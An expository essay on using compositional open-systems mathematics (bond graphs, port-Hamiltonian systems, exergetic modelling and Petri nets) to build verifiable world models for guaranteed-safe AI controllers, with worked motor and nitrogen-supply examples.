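# Compositional open-systems mathematics as a basis for verifiable AI world models

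## What must a verifiable world model provide?

In AI safety, a world model is a mathematical description of what can happen, and how likely it is, when an AI takes a given action. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly to mean a neural network that has learned to predict what follows an action. A world model is verifiable if people can prove statements about it, rather than only test it by running it many times. Some researchers want an AI that runs a power grid or a medicine supply chain to come with a proof that its actions stay within stated limits. Such a proof requires a model of the grid or supply chain.

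Open-systems mathematics is one candidate for supplying the model. It includes several ways to describe a part of the world and the points where other parts can act on it, so an engineer can build a large model by joining small ones. Bond graphs and port-Hamiltonian systems do this for physical machinery, and Petri nets do it for events and resources. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine, offers a common language for describing how the models join.

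### Guaranteed safe AI

Much of the recent interest goes back to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024 by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They used the term "guaranteed safe" for AI systems that carry a quantitative safety guarantee. They begin by criticising testing. If a driverless car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only on roads and among drivers like those in the test. The figure may no longer hold if human drivers get used to the car and start driving more aggressively around it. The estimate assumed that drivers would not change, and a world model would at least have made that assumption explicit, so that people could dispute it.

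The guarantee comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states precisely, in the terms of the world model, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier establishes how far the AI meets the specification in that model. Without a world model, a specification can restrict only the relation between the AI's inputs and outputs, for example by capping the dose that a medical system may recommend. Whether the patient comes to harm depends on facts about patients, and a proof can use those facts only if they are in a model.

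The paper also gives a formal version. Let S be the set of states of the world, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. The AI is a policy π, which takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A single distribution can express chance, such as a lorry breaking down on one trip in two hundred. A set can also express ignorance of the rate. If the rate is only known to lie between one in two hundred and one in fifty, the proof must hold for every rate in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model lists what a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the proof must hold for every action on the list. An accurate simulation of a human being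 would be far harder to read, and would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

With these pieces in place the guarantee has a simple form. In the model, controller and world together break the specification with probability at most ε:

P(π and m together break the specification between times t₀ and t₁) ≤ ε

The bound must hold for every starting state that meets a stated condition, and for every distribution that m allows. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses nearly the same form: if condition A holds at the start, the probability of condition B at a later time lies within a given range. The choice of ε is a judgement about acceptable risk rather than a mathematical result, and the proposal would ideally leave it to collective deliberation.

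One example of this form is the delayed vaccine shipment that ARIA (2026) describes in a post on supply chains. The controller may continue the journey, pause it in cold storage, change the route or send replacement stock, and it tries to minimise waste and delay. Separately, there must be a proof that it never delivers a batch that has failed its quality assessment, where "never" means "with probability at most ε".

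In the strongest case the verifier produces a certificate, a mathematical object that a small trusted program can check and that shows the system meets its specification. Finding a proof may be very hard even when checking it is easy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so an untrusted AI can do the searching. (Their definition also admits weaker results, such as an estimate of the risk that converges on a correct bound given enough computing time.) People can then ignore the proof and the inner workings of the AI, but they still need to examine the specification and the world model, because the checker won't detect an error in either.

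No one can yet offer this for the most capable general-purpose systems. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred participants, listed verifiable world models and systems built from smaller verified components as directions to pursue. The next edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026), still describes quantitative verification methods as neither common nor practical for frontier AI. A controller with a defined job in an engineered setting is a nearer prospect, and engineers already have models of such settings.

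### A ladder of world models

World models differ a great deal in how much safety they could support. Dalrymple and colleagues rank strategies for building them by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The ranking does not reflect how likely each strategy is to work.

| Level | Strategy |
|---|---|
| 0 | No world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the way the AI is built. |
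| 1 | A trained black-box simulator. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have written. |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have audited in full. |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law. |
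| 5 | No world model. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

A probabilistic causal model records which things influence which, and with what probabilities, so an auditor can examine those relationships. A black-box simulator may predict as well or better, but a reviewer can only test it case by case. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, since errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a middle course in which an agent refines a learned predictor and also builds a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can check.

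To define "sound abstraction" at level 4, let f be the true dynamics on detailed states, g the dynamics of the simplified model, and a the relation that links each detailed state to its simplified descriptions. The abstraction is sound if every outcome of taking one true step and then simplifying is also a possible outcome of simplifying first and then taking one step in the model. In the paper's notation, this is f∘a ⪯ a∘g, with each side read from left to right. Suppose a model of a storage tank has only the levels "low", "normal" and "full". If the real tank can become low within an hour from even one normal level, the model must allow a step from "normal" to "low". Because a sound abstraction omits no event that can happen, a system that is safe in the abstraction is also safe in the detailed world. The abstraction may also include events that never happen, which makes safety harder,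 and perhaps impossible, to prove.

Level 5 seems an odd choice for the top level, because a specification that must hold in every possible world cannot rely on any fact about this one, so it can guarantee few outcomes. In practice a system can mix levels, with strict models for its own sensors and looser ones for the people around it. The Safeguarded AI programme aims at levels 2 to 4, and open-systems mathematics can help most at levels 3 and 4, where someone has to read the model or prove things about it. Level 4 requires an immense amount of computation. To address this, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building models out of simpler models, as physicists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

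### Open systems, interfaces and composition

An open system is a system described together with the points at which its surroundings can act on it. A September 2026 post by ARIA works through the example of a liquid nitrogen tank behind a factory. The factory draws nitrogen through one pipe, and a road tanker refills the tank through another. A gauge sends the level to the supplier. Heat leaks in through the walls and boils off some of the liquid, and a relief valve lets gas out when the pressure gets too high. These points make up the tank's interface, the part of an open system through which it has all its interactions with other systems. With a model of the tank and its interface, an engineer can work out the level for any pattern of deliveries, withdrawals and weather without knowing what the factory makes.

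Composition means building a larger system by connecting the interfaces of smaller ones. The tank's outlet connects to the factory, its inlet to the tanker's hose, and its gauge to the supplier's ordering rule. The result is another open system, since the weather still acts on it and the tanker has other customers. The engineer can then connect it to a road network or a second factory.

Composition can also create faults that none of the parts has. In one variant of the example, the supplier ignores the gauge and sends a tanker each time the factory has drawn eight units of nitrogen. The rule is a sensible way to replace what the factory uses, but it doesn't account for what boils off. If enough boils away, the tank runs dry when the factory has drawn, say, six units since the last order. Production stops, so the count never reaches eight and no tanker comes. An inspector who examined the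 tank, the factory and the ordering rule one at a time could easily pass all of them.

### Why not build one large model?

In a small system, we can catch such a fault by modeling the whole system at once and checking every state it can reach. A program starts from the initial state, tries every event that could happen next, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. If it never finds an empty tank with no order on its way, then no sequence of events can lead to that state.

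Checking every possible state of a system is difficult because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. A joint state lists the state of every component, so 30 components with 10 states each have 10³⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about thirty trillion years. Taken separately, the same components have only 300 states in total. Each additional component adds ten states to that total but multiplies the number of joint states by ten. Computer scientists call this state explosion. They have methods that handle many states together, and these work on some very large systems, but in the worst case the growth is still exponential. Continuous quantities, such as temperature, are harder still. ARIA notes that exhaustive checking needs a finite number of states and does not apply directly to models containing real-valued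 data.

A single model is also harder for people to maintain. A change to one pump may force engineers to redo a proof about the whole plant, and one team rarely understands all of a large system. Dalrymple gives the example of a lockdown that changes demand on the power grid. The epidemic experts and the grid experts would each want to maintain their own model. The programme's first applications are supposed to be of this kind, with parts that scientists already understand, so the main difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts".

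Working with 300 states instead of 10³⁰ is useful only if results about the parts can be combined into a result about the whole. The nitrogen supplier's ordering rule shows that this may not be possible.

### Six tests

These demands conflict, and a formalism can meet some of them very well and others badly. This section therefore uses six tests to assess them separately.

1. *Range of systems.* Can the formalism express what matters for safety in a real application? That usually means continuous physics, discrete events, chance and plain ignorance, often in the same system. Dalrymple adds that it must have room for neural networks, since the controller under test will often contain one.

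2. *Ease of composition.* Two teams should be able to connect their models without rewriting either. Dalrymple (2024), in *Compositional World Modelling*, judged that existing languages for digital twins (computer replicas of physical equipment), Modelica among them, could not adequately express probabilistic models of real systems or track versions of them, let alone hold proofs about neural controllers. Dalrymple was arguing for a new language at the time, so the verdict is an interested one.

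3. *Guarantees that survive composition.* A compositional guarantee is a property of a whole system that follows from properties of its parts and the way they are connected. It matters which safety properties have this character and what conditions they need. One awkward case is a component with no specification of its own. Nobody can fully define what it means for an image classifier to be correct, even where the safety of the whole car is easy to define.

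4. *Size that can be checked.* A guarantee may exist in principle and still take longer to compute than anyone can wait. The useful evidence is the size of the systems that people have in fact verified, and how the cost grew as they added parts.

5. *Legibility to human reviewers.* If the certificate rests on the world model, experts in the domain have to be able to read the model and find mistakes in it. Those experts are more likely to be grid engineers or pharmacists than mathematicians. A notation that only category theorists can follow would fail this test however sound its theorems.

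6. *Match to the world.* Every guarantee of this kind is a statement about m. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of what that costs. Suppose an AI provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step. Then over n steps the AI meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, this comes to about 90 per cent, a much weaker assurance than the word "proof" suggests. A better theorem does not improve the figure. Only a smaller δ or a shorter run does, and δ has to come from evidence about the world.

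## How do bond graphs and port-Hamiltonian systems join physical parts?

When a motor is connected to a pump, the two affect each other by passing energy along the shaft. A battery and a lamp do the same through a wire, as do a hot pipe and the surrounding air through the pipe wall. Energy has the same unit in all these cases, so engineers can describe each part by the energy that crosses its boundary and then join the descriptions. Bond graphs are diagrams of this kind, and port-Hamiltonian systems are the matching equations. Writing a model in port-Hamiltonian form also gives a limit on its stored energy with almost no extra work.

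### Bond graphs

Henry Paynter, an engineer at MIT, developed bond graphs from his work on hydroelectric plants. In these plants, water runs down a pipe and turns a turbine, which drives a generator that feeds an electric line. The pipe behaves much like the line, and the turbine much like the generator. The differences disappeared once Paynter reduced them to equations for a computer simulation. Paynter (2000), in *The Gestation and Birth of Bond Graphs*, recalls waking on 24 April 1959, the day of a lecture, with the last piece of the notation in mind. A book followed in 1961, but the method took nearly twenty more years to become widely known.

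Each link in a bond graph, called a bond, carries power between two parts. It has two variables, effort and flow, and their product is the power. Lynch (2022), in *Relational Composition of Physical Systems*, lists the usual pairs:

| Domain | Effort | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Motion in a line | Force | Velocity |
| Rotation | Torque | Speed of rotation |
| Electricity | Voltage | Current |
| Fluids in pipes | Pressure | Volume per second |
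| Chemistry | Chemical potential | Mass per second |
| Heat | Temperature | Entropy per second |

We can derive these pairs from the energy a part stores. A capacitor with capacitance C and charge q holds the energy H = q²/2C. By the chain rule, that energy changes at the rate (q/C)(dq/dt). The factor q/C is the voltage and dq/dt is the current, so the rate is voltage times current. The same calculation works for a spring, a moving mass or an inductor. In each case, one factor is the rate at which the stored quantity changes, and the other is the energy added per unit increase in that quantity.

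Port-Hamiltonian theory always uses "flow" for the rate of change of the stored quantity. An inductor stores magnetic flux, whose rate of change is a voltage. Its flow is therefore a voltage and its effort a current, the reverse of the table. Their product is still the power, and the energy accounts are the same.

Storage elements, such as capacitors, springs and flywheels, sit at the ends of bonds, as do loss elements, such as resistors and brakes, which turn useful energy into heat. Source elements supply power from outside. An ideal battery fixes an effort, and a pump that delivers a set number of litres per second fixes a flow. Transformers and gyrators sit between bonds and pass power on without storing or losing any. A gearbox is a transformer, since the torque on one side is proportional to the torque on the other. In a gyrator, the effort on one side is proportional to the flow on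 the other. An electric motor contains a gyrator. A current i produces a torque Ki, and a speed ω produces an opposing voltage Kω, with the same constant K. The electrical power going in, Kω·i, therefore equals the mechanical power coming out, Ki·ω.

Bonds meet at junctions, an idea that came to Paynter overnight. At a 0-junction, all the efforts are equal and the flows sum to zero. For example, appliances plugged into one socket share a voltage and divide the current. At a 1-junction, all the flows are equal and the efforts sum to zero, as with the currents and voltages of components in a single loop of wire. These rules extend Kirchhoff's two laws for electric circuits to the joining of any physical parts. The total power at a 0-junction is e(f₁ + … + fₙ) = e·0 = 0, and swapping effort and flow in this argument shows that the total power at a 1-junction is also zero.

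A bond does not fix which of its variables is the input. The same bond graph of a motor applies whether a battery drives the shaft or a falling weight turns the shaft and charges the battery. This helps with composition because a team modelling the motor need not know whether another team's model will determine the voltage or the current. Someone must choose the input before computing a result, and Paynter marked this choice with the causal stroke, which predates the junctions.

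### The power balance

To turn a bond graph into equations, collect all the stored quantities (charges, fluxes, momenta) into a state x, and let H(x) be the total stored energy, called the Hamiltonian. Its gradient ∇H is the list of efforts. The form that engineers use most for control, which van der Schaft (2024), in *Port-Hamiltonian nonlinear systems*, derives from these ingredients, is

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H + Gu

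y = Gᵀ∇H

Here u lists the inputs at the ports and y lists the matching outputs, paired so that yᵀu is the power entering from outside. The matrix J describes how the storage elements exchange energy, R describes the losses, and G describes where the inputs act on the system. All three may depend on the state.

The definition puts two requirements on these matrices. J must be skew-symmetric, meaning Jᵀ = −J. R must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning zᵀRz ≥ 0 for every vector z. To see what they achieve, apply the chain rule to the stored energy:

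dH/dt = ∇HᵀJ∇H − ∇HᵀR∇H + ∇HᵀGu

The term with J is zero. It is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, but transposing it also reverses its sign because Jᵀ = −J, and only zero equals its own negative. In physical terms, whatever energy J takes from one storage element it delivers to another. The term with R can only reduce the energy. The last term is yᵀu, the supplied power. Therefore

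dH/dt = yᵀu − ∇HᵀR∇H ≤ yᵀu

Over any period, then, the stored energy grows by no more than the energy supplied. If H also has a lower bound, the system is passive. Without that bound, a system could supply energy forever. Lynch describes a "gravitational battery" that stores energy by lifting bricks, with H = mgh. If the bricks could fall forever in the model, the battery would satisfy the inequality and still be an inexhaustible source of power.

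Proving that a general nonlinear system is passive requires finding a function that acts as stored energy, and there is no recipe for finding one. van der Schaft (2017), in *Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, points out that the passivity of a port-Hamiltonian model follows from the form in which it is written. A reviewer only has to check the two matrix conditions and that H is bounded below. Every linear system that is passive with a positive definite quadratic storage function can be written in this form, but some passive nonlinear systems cannot. One of van der Schaft's examples is dx₁/dt = x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u, with output x₁²x₂ and H = ½x₁²x₂². It loses no energy, but a suitable J would need the entry 1/(x₁x₂), which becomes infinite when either variable reaches zero.

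### Why a joined system keeps the form

Junctions, transformers and gyrators all conserve power, and port-Hamiltonian theory gathers them into one object called a Dirac structure. Take k bonds, with flows f and efforts e. A Dirac structure D is a linear space of allowed pairs (f, e) such that

- eᵀf = 0 for every pair in D, and
- D has dimension k.

The equation eᵀf = 0 rules out creating or losing power, and the dimension sets the number of constraints. There are 2k variables, so a space of dimension k is defined by k independent equations. A 0-junction with three bonds, for example, has three equations, two that make the efforts equal and one that makes the flows sum to zero. With a fourth independent equation, the junction would still conserve power but would over-constrain the parts connected to it. With only two, it could not conserve power, because the space would have dimension four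 and a power-conserving space can have dimension at most k, which is three here.

Now suppose two Dirac structures, A and B, share a port. van der Schaft and Maschke (2011), in *Port-Hamiltonian systems on graphs*, define their composition as the set of outer values (f_A, e_A, f_B, e_B) for which some shared pair (f, e) exists with

(f_A, e_A, f, e) in A and (f_B, e_B, −f, e) in B

The minus sign is there because whatever flows out of one system flows into the other. The composition theorem states that the result is again a Dirac structure. Power is conserved because A gives e_Aᵀf_A + eᵀf = 0, B gives e_Bᵀf_B − eᵀf = 0, and adding them cancels the shared port's terms.

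To check the dimension, let A have a outer bonds, B have b, and let them share c. Before the connection, the two structures together allow a + b + 2c independent values. Connecting them adds 2c equations, which make the shared efforts equal and the shared flows opposite. If these equations are all independent, a + b values remain, which is the dimension we need. But some equations may be redundant. If we connect two ideal short circuits, for example, the equation that makes their voltages equal adds nothing, because both voltages are already zero. A current of any size can then circulate between them without affecting anything outside. In general, there is exactly one such internal value with no outside effect for each redundant equation, and dropping these values brings the dimension back to a + b.

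The joined system's stored energy is the sum H₁ + … + H_N of the parts' energies, and the parts' losses remain separate, as before. The whole is again port-Hamiltonian, and it is passive if each part's energy has a lower bound. This guarantee is fully compositional, so thirty passive parts need only thirty separate checks, even though they may have 10³⁰ joint states, and an engineer who adds a thirty-first part does not have to recheck the other thirty.

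The theorem covers only constant Dirac structures, but in a robot arm the relation between joint speeds and hand speed changes with the pose. *New insights in the geometry and interconnection of port-Hamiltonian systems* (Barbero-Liñán, Cendra and colleagues, 2018) gives the extra conditions for structures that vary with the state. Certain subspaces must keep the same dimension from one state to the next, or the composed structure may not vary smoothly.

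A joined model may also be awkward to use. Two capacitors in parallel must have the same voltage, so their charges can't vary independently and the model contains an algebraic equation alongside the differential ones. *Automated Generation of Explicit Port-Hamiltonian Models from Multi-Bond Graphs* (2019) reports that every well-posed bond graph has a port-Hamiltonian form of this implicit kind, which is meant for simulation. Controller design requires an explicit form like the one with J, R and G, which a well-posed bond graph may not have.

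### A speed limit for a motor

van der Schaft (2020), in *Nonlinear Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, builds a direct-current motor from six parts: a voltage source, a coil with inductance L, its resistance r, a gyrator with constant K, a rotor with inertia M, and friction with coefficient b. The electrical parts lie in one loop and carry the same current i, so they meet at a 1-junction. The mechanical parts turn at the same speed ω, so they meet at another. The gyrator joins the two.

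```
        inductor           inertia
            |                 |
voltage --- 1 --- gyrator --- 1 --- load
            |                 |
        resistor          friction
```

The coil stores the flux φ = Li and the rotor stores the angular momentum p = Mω. Let V be the source voltage and τ the torque that the load applies to the shaft, which is negative when the load resists the motion. Setting the voltages at one junction and the torques at the other to sum to zero gives

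dφ/dt = V − ri − Kω

dp/dt = Ki − bω + τ

The stored energy is H = ½Li² + ½Mω², so its gradient with respect to (φ, p) is (i, ω). In the port-Hamiltonian form, J has the entries −K and K off its diagonal, R has r and b on its diagonal, and G is the identity matrix. The power balance is

dH/dt = Vi + τω − ri² − bω²

A rotor with inertia 0.5 kg m² starts at 4 rad/s with no current in the coil, so the stored energy H is initially ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4 J. If the net energy supplied through the two ports since the start never exceeds 5 J, then by passivity H never exceeds 4 + 5 = 9 J. The coil's share cannot be negative, so ½ × 0.5 × ω² ≤ 9 and the speed never exceeds 6 rad/s.

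The proof covers every voltage pattern that respects the energy allowance, including untested ones, without any simulation. It also needs no values for r, b, K or L, so the limit would still hold if the resistance doubled as the coil warmed up. The proof does depend on the rotor's inertia. If the true inertia were 0.3 kg m², the same argument would allow 7.4 J and a speed of about 7 rad/s, so a proof based on the wrong inertia would certify a limit that the real motor could exceed.

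The allowance must hold at every moment, because a motor that takes in 20 J and later returns 15 J has used a net 5 J but may have run far too fast in between. It must also count energy exchanged through the shaft, because a crane motor lowering a heavy load receives energy from the load.

For a motor in steady use, the bound soon becomes useless because it includes the energy supplied but leaves out the energy lost. Suppose the motor holds 4 rad/s while resistance and friction dissipate 10 W. After a minute the source has supplied 600 J, and the bound allows a speed of about 49 rad/s, even though the motor is still turning at 4 rad/s.

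There is a remedy when the inputs are constant: measure energy relative to the steady state x̄. van der Schaft uses the shifted Hamiltonian

Ĥ(x) = H(x) − ∇H(x̄)ᵀ(x − x̄) − H(x̄)

If J, R and G are constant and H is convex, Ĥ has its minimum at x̄ and never increases while the inputs keep their steady values, which makes it a Lyapunov function. For the motor, Ĥ is ½L(i − ī)² + ½M(ω − ω̄)². If a jolt leaves the motor with 1 J of shifted energy around a steady speed of 4 rad/s, its speed stays between 2 and 6 rad/s as long as the voltage and load torque stay constant.

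van der Schaft applies the same method to a common model of a power network and shows that a steady state is stable if the phase differences across all the lines are below 90 degrees. That is a useful result about a large and important kind of system, but the model treats the lines as having no resistance and the voltage at each node as having a constant amplitude. A proof in this model cannot rule out a collapse in voltage, because the model contains no such event. Its "energy" is not quite physical energy either. The term that looks like friction represents a restoring torque, so a reader cannot take the port-Hamiltonian form by itself as evidence that the physics is right.

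### What passivity leaves out

Most safety limits are not limits on energy. A slowly turning robot arm has little kinetic energy but can still push someone against a wall. The motor's Hamiltonian does not contain the shaft's angle, so limiting the energy does not limit the angle. In van der Schaft's example with H = ½x₁²x₂², x₁ grows exponentially with no input while H stays constant. Where energy does limit a variable, the limit may be too loose to help. If the motor's coil has an inductance of 0.01 henries, 9 J allows a current of about 42 A, which could be far more than the wire can safely carry.

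Passivity doesn't limit how long a system takes to settle. A brake that takes an hour to stop a shaft is as passive as one that takes a second. If a system has some damping, engineers can often prove that it eventually settles at its target, but a safety specification usually has to state how soon.

It also doesn't cover software. In the motor example, the supply has to stay below 5 J, and if a program enforces that limit, the energy proof assumes the program is correct. The nitrogen supplier from the earlier example would pass any energy check even though its ordering rule ignored boil-off. The mistake was in how the supplier counted, so the tank, pipes and valves could all be passive.

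### How a digital controller can break passivity

A controller can itself be a port-Hamiltonian system. In what van der Schaft calls control by interconnection, the engineer joins the controller to the machine through a power-conserving connection, so the composition theorem applies to the pair. For example, the controller might imitate a spring that pulls the shaft towards a chosen angle. For some systems, mainly outside mechanics, losses in the machine severely restrict what such a controller can do. These equations also describe a controller that reacts continuously, whereas a computer reads its sensors at intervals and usually holds its output constant in between.

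Suppose a computer makes the motor imitate a spring of stiffness k centred on angle zero. It reads the angle θ, applies the torque −kθ, and holds that torque until the next reading, while the shaft turns a further Δθ. This does −kθΔθ of work on the shaft. A real spring's torque would change as the shaft turned, so it would do −kθΔθ − ½k(Δθ)² of work. The shaft therefore receives an extra ½k(Δθ)² of energy between readings. Because Δθ is squared, this error is positive whichever way the shaft turns, so the errors add up over time.

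If the imitation spring has a stiffness of 50 N m/rad and readings come every hundredth of a second, a shaft moving at 4 rad/s turns 0.04 rad between readings and gains 0.04 J each time. At that speed it gains 4 J per second, which would use up the earlier 5 J allowance in little more than a second. The extra energy comes from the motor's power supply. The motor is still passive but the imitation spring is not, so the theorem no longer covers the two together. The shaft may swing further each time instead of settling.

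Friction can absorb the surplus energy. Over an interval of length T, friction with coefficient b removes at least b(Δθ)²/T, so the shaft gains no net energy if b ≥ kT/2. In this example, b must be at least 0.25 N m s/rad. A stiffer spring or a slower computer needs more friction, and a delay between reading the angle and applying the torque usually increases the friction needed. Alternatively, the program can track the energy it has sent out and cut the torque when its energy budget is used up. That can work well, but the guarantee then depends on the program, its clock and its sensors, each of which must be justified separately.

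### Adding heat

An ordinary port-Hamiltonian model lets energy disappear into resistors and brakes. The energy actually turns into heat, and van der Schaft explains that a model may leave the heat out if it doesn't affect the other variables. Leaving it out often works for motors and circuits. It fails for a gas, because the gas's internal energy depends on its volume as well as its entropy, so it would also fail for the nitrogen tank, where boil-off raises the pressure.

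Lohmayer, Lynch and Leyendecker (2024), in *Exergetic Port-Hamiltonian Systems Modeling Language*, put the heat back. Their language replaces stored energy with exergy, the greatest amount of work that an ideal machine could extract from a system by bringing it into equilibrium with its surroundings. A tank of water at room temperature holds a great deal of thermal energy but no exergy, since no engine can run on it without something colder. For a gas with energy E, entropy s and volume v, in surroundings at temperature θ₀ and pressure π₀, the exergy is

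H = E − θ₀s + π₀v

up to a constant. Heat arriving at temperature θ counts only for the fraction 1 − θ₀/θ of its energy, which is the efficiency of an ideal heat engine. At 600 K, with surroundings at 300 K, that is half.

The language has four classes of basic component. Storage components hold energy, reversible components pass it on through Dirac structures, irreversible components describe processes such as friction and heat conduction, and environment components represent the surroundings. Friction, for example, conserves total energy while increasing entropy. At speed v, a friction component with coefficient d exerts a force dv, so it removes energy from the motion at the rate dv². It also produces entropy at the rate dv²/θ, where θ is the temperature. Multiplying this rate by θ gives the rate of heat production, dv², which equals the rate at which the motion loses energy.

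Lohmayer and colleagues prove that any isolated system in their language obeys the first and second laws of thermodynamics, along with Onsager's reciprocal relations, a symmetry in how one irreversible process drives another. The two laws hold for the whole system because reversible components conserve energy and entropy, irreversible ones conserve energy and never destroy entropy, and the connections conserve both. A modeller can therefore replace a simple damper with a detailed one that warms up and keep the thermodynamic guarantee, provided the interfaces match.

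Lohmayer and colleagues' notation is stricter than a bond graph. They object that bond-graph users must choose the direction of positive power for each link, and sometimes also which variable is the effort. Their diagrams, which build on the wiring diagrams of category theory, have one kind of junction and a fixed sign convention. Each port is labelled with a physical quantity, such as charge or entropy, and only ports with the same quantity can connect. This catches some mistakes before anyone runs the model, but a user can still attach two storage components to one junction, which the language is supposed to forbid. Its designers don't yet have a complete list of such rules.

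*DC shunt motor*, a worked example in the documentation for EPHS software, builds a motor from separate models of its fixed and rotating parts. The software then assembles the equations, including one for the rotor's entropy, which rises at the rate (dω² + ri²)/θ. The numerator is the sum of the two losses that the earlier motor model discarded. With temperature in the model, an engineer can write a specification such as "the coil never exceeds 120 °C", although proving it takes more than the laws of thermodynamics, since those laws also hold for a motor that burns out. According to the documentation, the software can produce the equations of an open system like this motor but cannot yet simulate it.

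## How do Petri nets model events, resources and chance?

Petri nets model which events can happen, in what order, and what each one uses up. An engineer would need this kind of model to find the mistake in the earlier example, where the nitrogen supplier could let a tank run dry by counting the wrong thing. An energy calculation would not reveal it. Carl Adam Petri introduced the nets in a 1962 dissertation, and researchers have since added timing, probabilities and physics, which his version lacked. The Safeguarded AI programme is building on one of the most elaborate versions, the stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net (SDCPN).

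### Places, tokens and firing

A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which represent events. A token can stand for a unit of some resource or for a condition that currently holds. Arrows called arcs run from places to transitions and from transitions to places, and each arc has a whole-number weight. The state of the net, called its marking, is the number of tokens in each place.

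Petri nets have only one rule to learn, as Murata explained in *Petri Nets* (1989). A transition is enabled if each of its input places holds at least as many tokens as the weight of the arc leading from it. An enabled transition may or may not fire. If it fires, it removes that many tokens from each input place and adds to each output place as many tokens as the weight of the arc leading to it. Murata's example is the reaction 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O, which removes two hydrogen tokens and one oxygen token and adds two water tokens. Starting from two tokens of each gas, it can fire once, which leaves one oxygen token and no hydrogen to react with it.

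### The nitrogen tank as a Petri net

In ARIA's version of the gas-supply example, the customer's tank can hold 54 units of liquid nitrogen and starts with 42. Once the level falls to 15, the supplier can order a load of 12 units. At most two loads can be on order at once, and there is one tanker. A Petri net with six places and five transitions can model this system if we leave out the relief valve and the production line. The table shows the starting marking and how each firing changes it.

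| Place | Start | Draw | Boil off | Order | Dispatch | Deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 42 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +12 |
| Empty space | 12 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −12 |
| Order permits | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Orders waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tanker at depot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Tanker on the road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The place for empty space lets the net check whether the liquid is low. The firing rule can require a place to hold at least a certain number of tokens, but not at most a certain number, so it cannot directly express "order when the liquid is at 15 or below". This condition is equivalent to having at least 39 units of empty space, so the order transition can take 39 tokens from that place and put them straight back.

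The last five columns form the incidence matrix N. Suppose that in some run of events each transition t fires xₜ times. The changes add up, so the marking goes from M to

M′ = M + Nx

Now give each place a weight and collect the weights in a vector y. If yᵀN = 0, then

yᵀM′ = yᵀM + yᵀNx = yᵀM

The weighted total, called an invariant, stays the same whatever events occur and in whatever order. In the table, the first two rows cancel in every column, so liquid plus empty space is always 54. No place can hold a negative number of tokens, so the tank can never hold more than 54 units. Similarly, permits, waiting orders and the load on the road always add up to two, and the tanker is always either at the depot or on the road. Finding every such y only requires solving linear equations, which a computer can do quickly even for a large net. As with the power balance of a port-Hamiltonian system,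 a reviewer can check the matrix without running a simulation.

However, the matrix does not include the reorder level. The order transition returns the 39 tokens it takes, so its net effect on empty space is zero, and the three totals would be the same if the supplier reordered at 5 units or at 50. Properties that depend on the reorder level need a different proof. For example, ARIA points out that under this rule the tank never becomes full enough to vent. This can be proved using the sum of the liquid in the tank and 12 units for each load on order, which starts at 42. Draws and boil-off lower this sum, while dispatches and deliveries leave it unchanged. Only an order raises it, and an order requires at most 15 units in the tank and at most one other load on order, so the new sum is at most 15 + 24 = 39. The liquid therefore never rises above its starting level of 42.

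### A deadlock caused by evaporation

The faulty rule from the earlier example places an order for every eight units drawn. In the net, each draw adds a token to a new place, the counter, and the order transition removes eight tokens from the counter instead of checking the empty space.

If the factory draws seven units and the other 35 boil away, no liquid is left, so neither a draw nor boil-off can fire. The counter holds seven tokens, so the supplier can't order, and without an order there is nothing to dispatch or deliver. Production never restarts because no transition is enabled, a state called deadlock.

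The original rule cannot deadlock. When the tank is empty, it has room for 54 units, so the supplier can order unless two loads are already on order. If two are, the tanker can either leave with a load or, if it is already on the road, deliver one. But the tank can still run dry under this rule because the net doesn't model time, so the factory can draw all 42 units before anyone places an order. A plain Petri net can show that the supply chain never deadlocks, but not that the tanker arrives in time.

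### Four checks

A program can find the deadlock by the exhaustive search described earlier, firing every enabled transition from each marking it finds. This search builds the reachability graph, which has a node for each marking that can occur and an arrow for each firing (Esparza, *Petri Nets*, 2017). If the program always explores the oldest unexplored marking first, it also finds the shortest route to any error. For the original ordering rule, the three totals allow at most 55 levels of liquid and five arrangements of orders and tanker, so there are at most 275 markings, which a computer can list almost instantly.

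Reachability means that the net can get from one given marking to another. For example, an engineer might ask whether the tank can ever be empty with no order on its way. Coverability is looser and means that the net can reach a marking with *at least* the stated tokens. Whether ten or more machines can fail at once is a coverability question, since the rest of the factory may be in any state. Boundedness means that each place has a limit on its number of tokens. The totals above prove this for the gas supply. If a place has no limit, the modeller has often forgotten a constraint, such as a cap on the number of orders.

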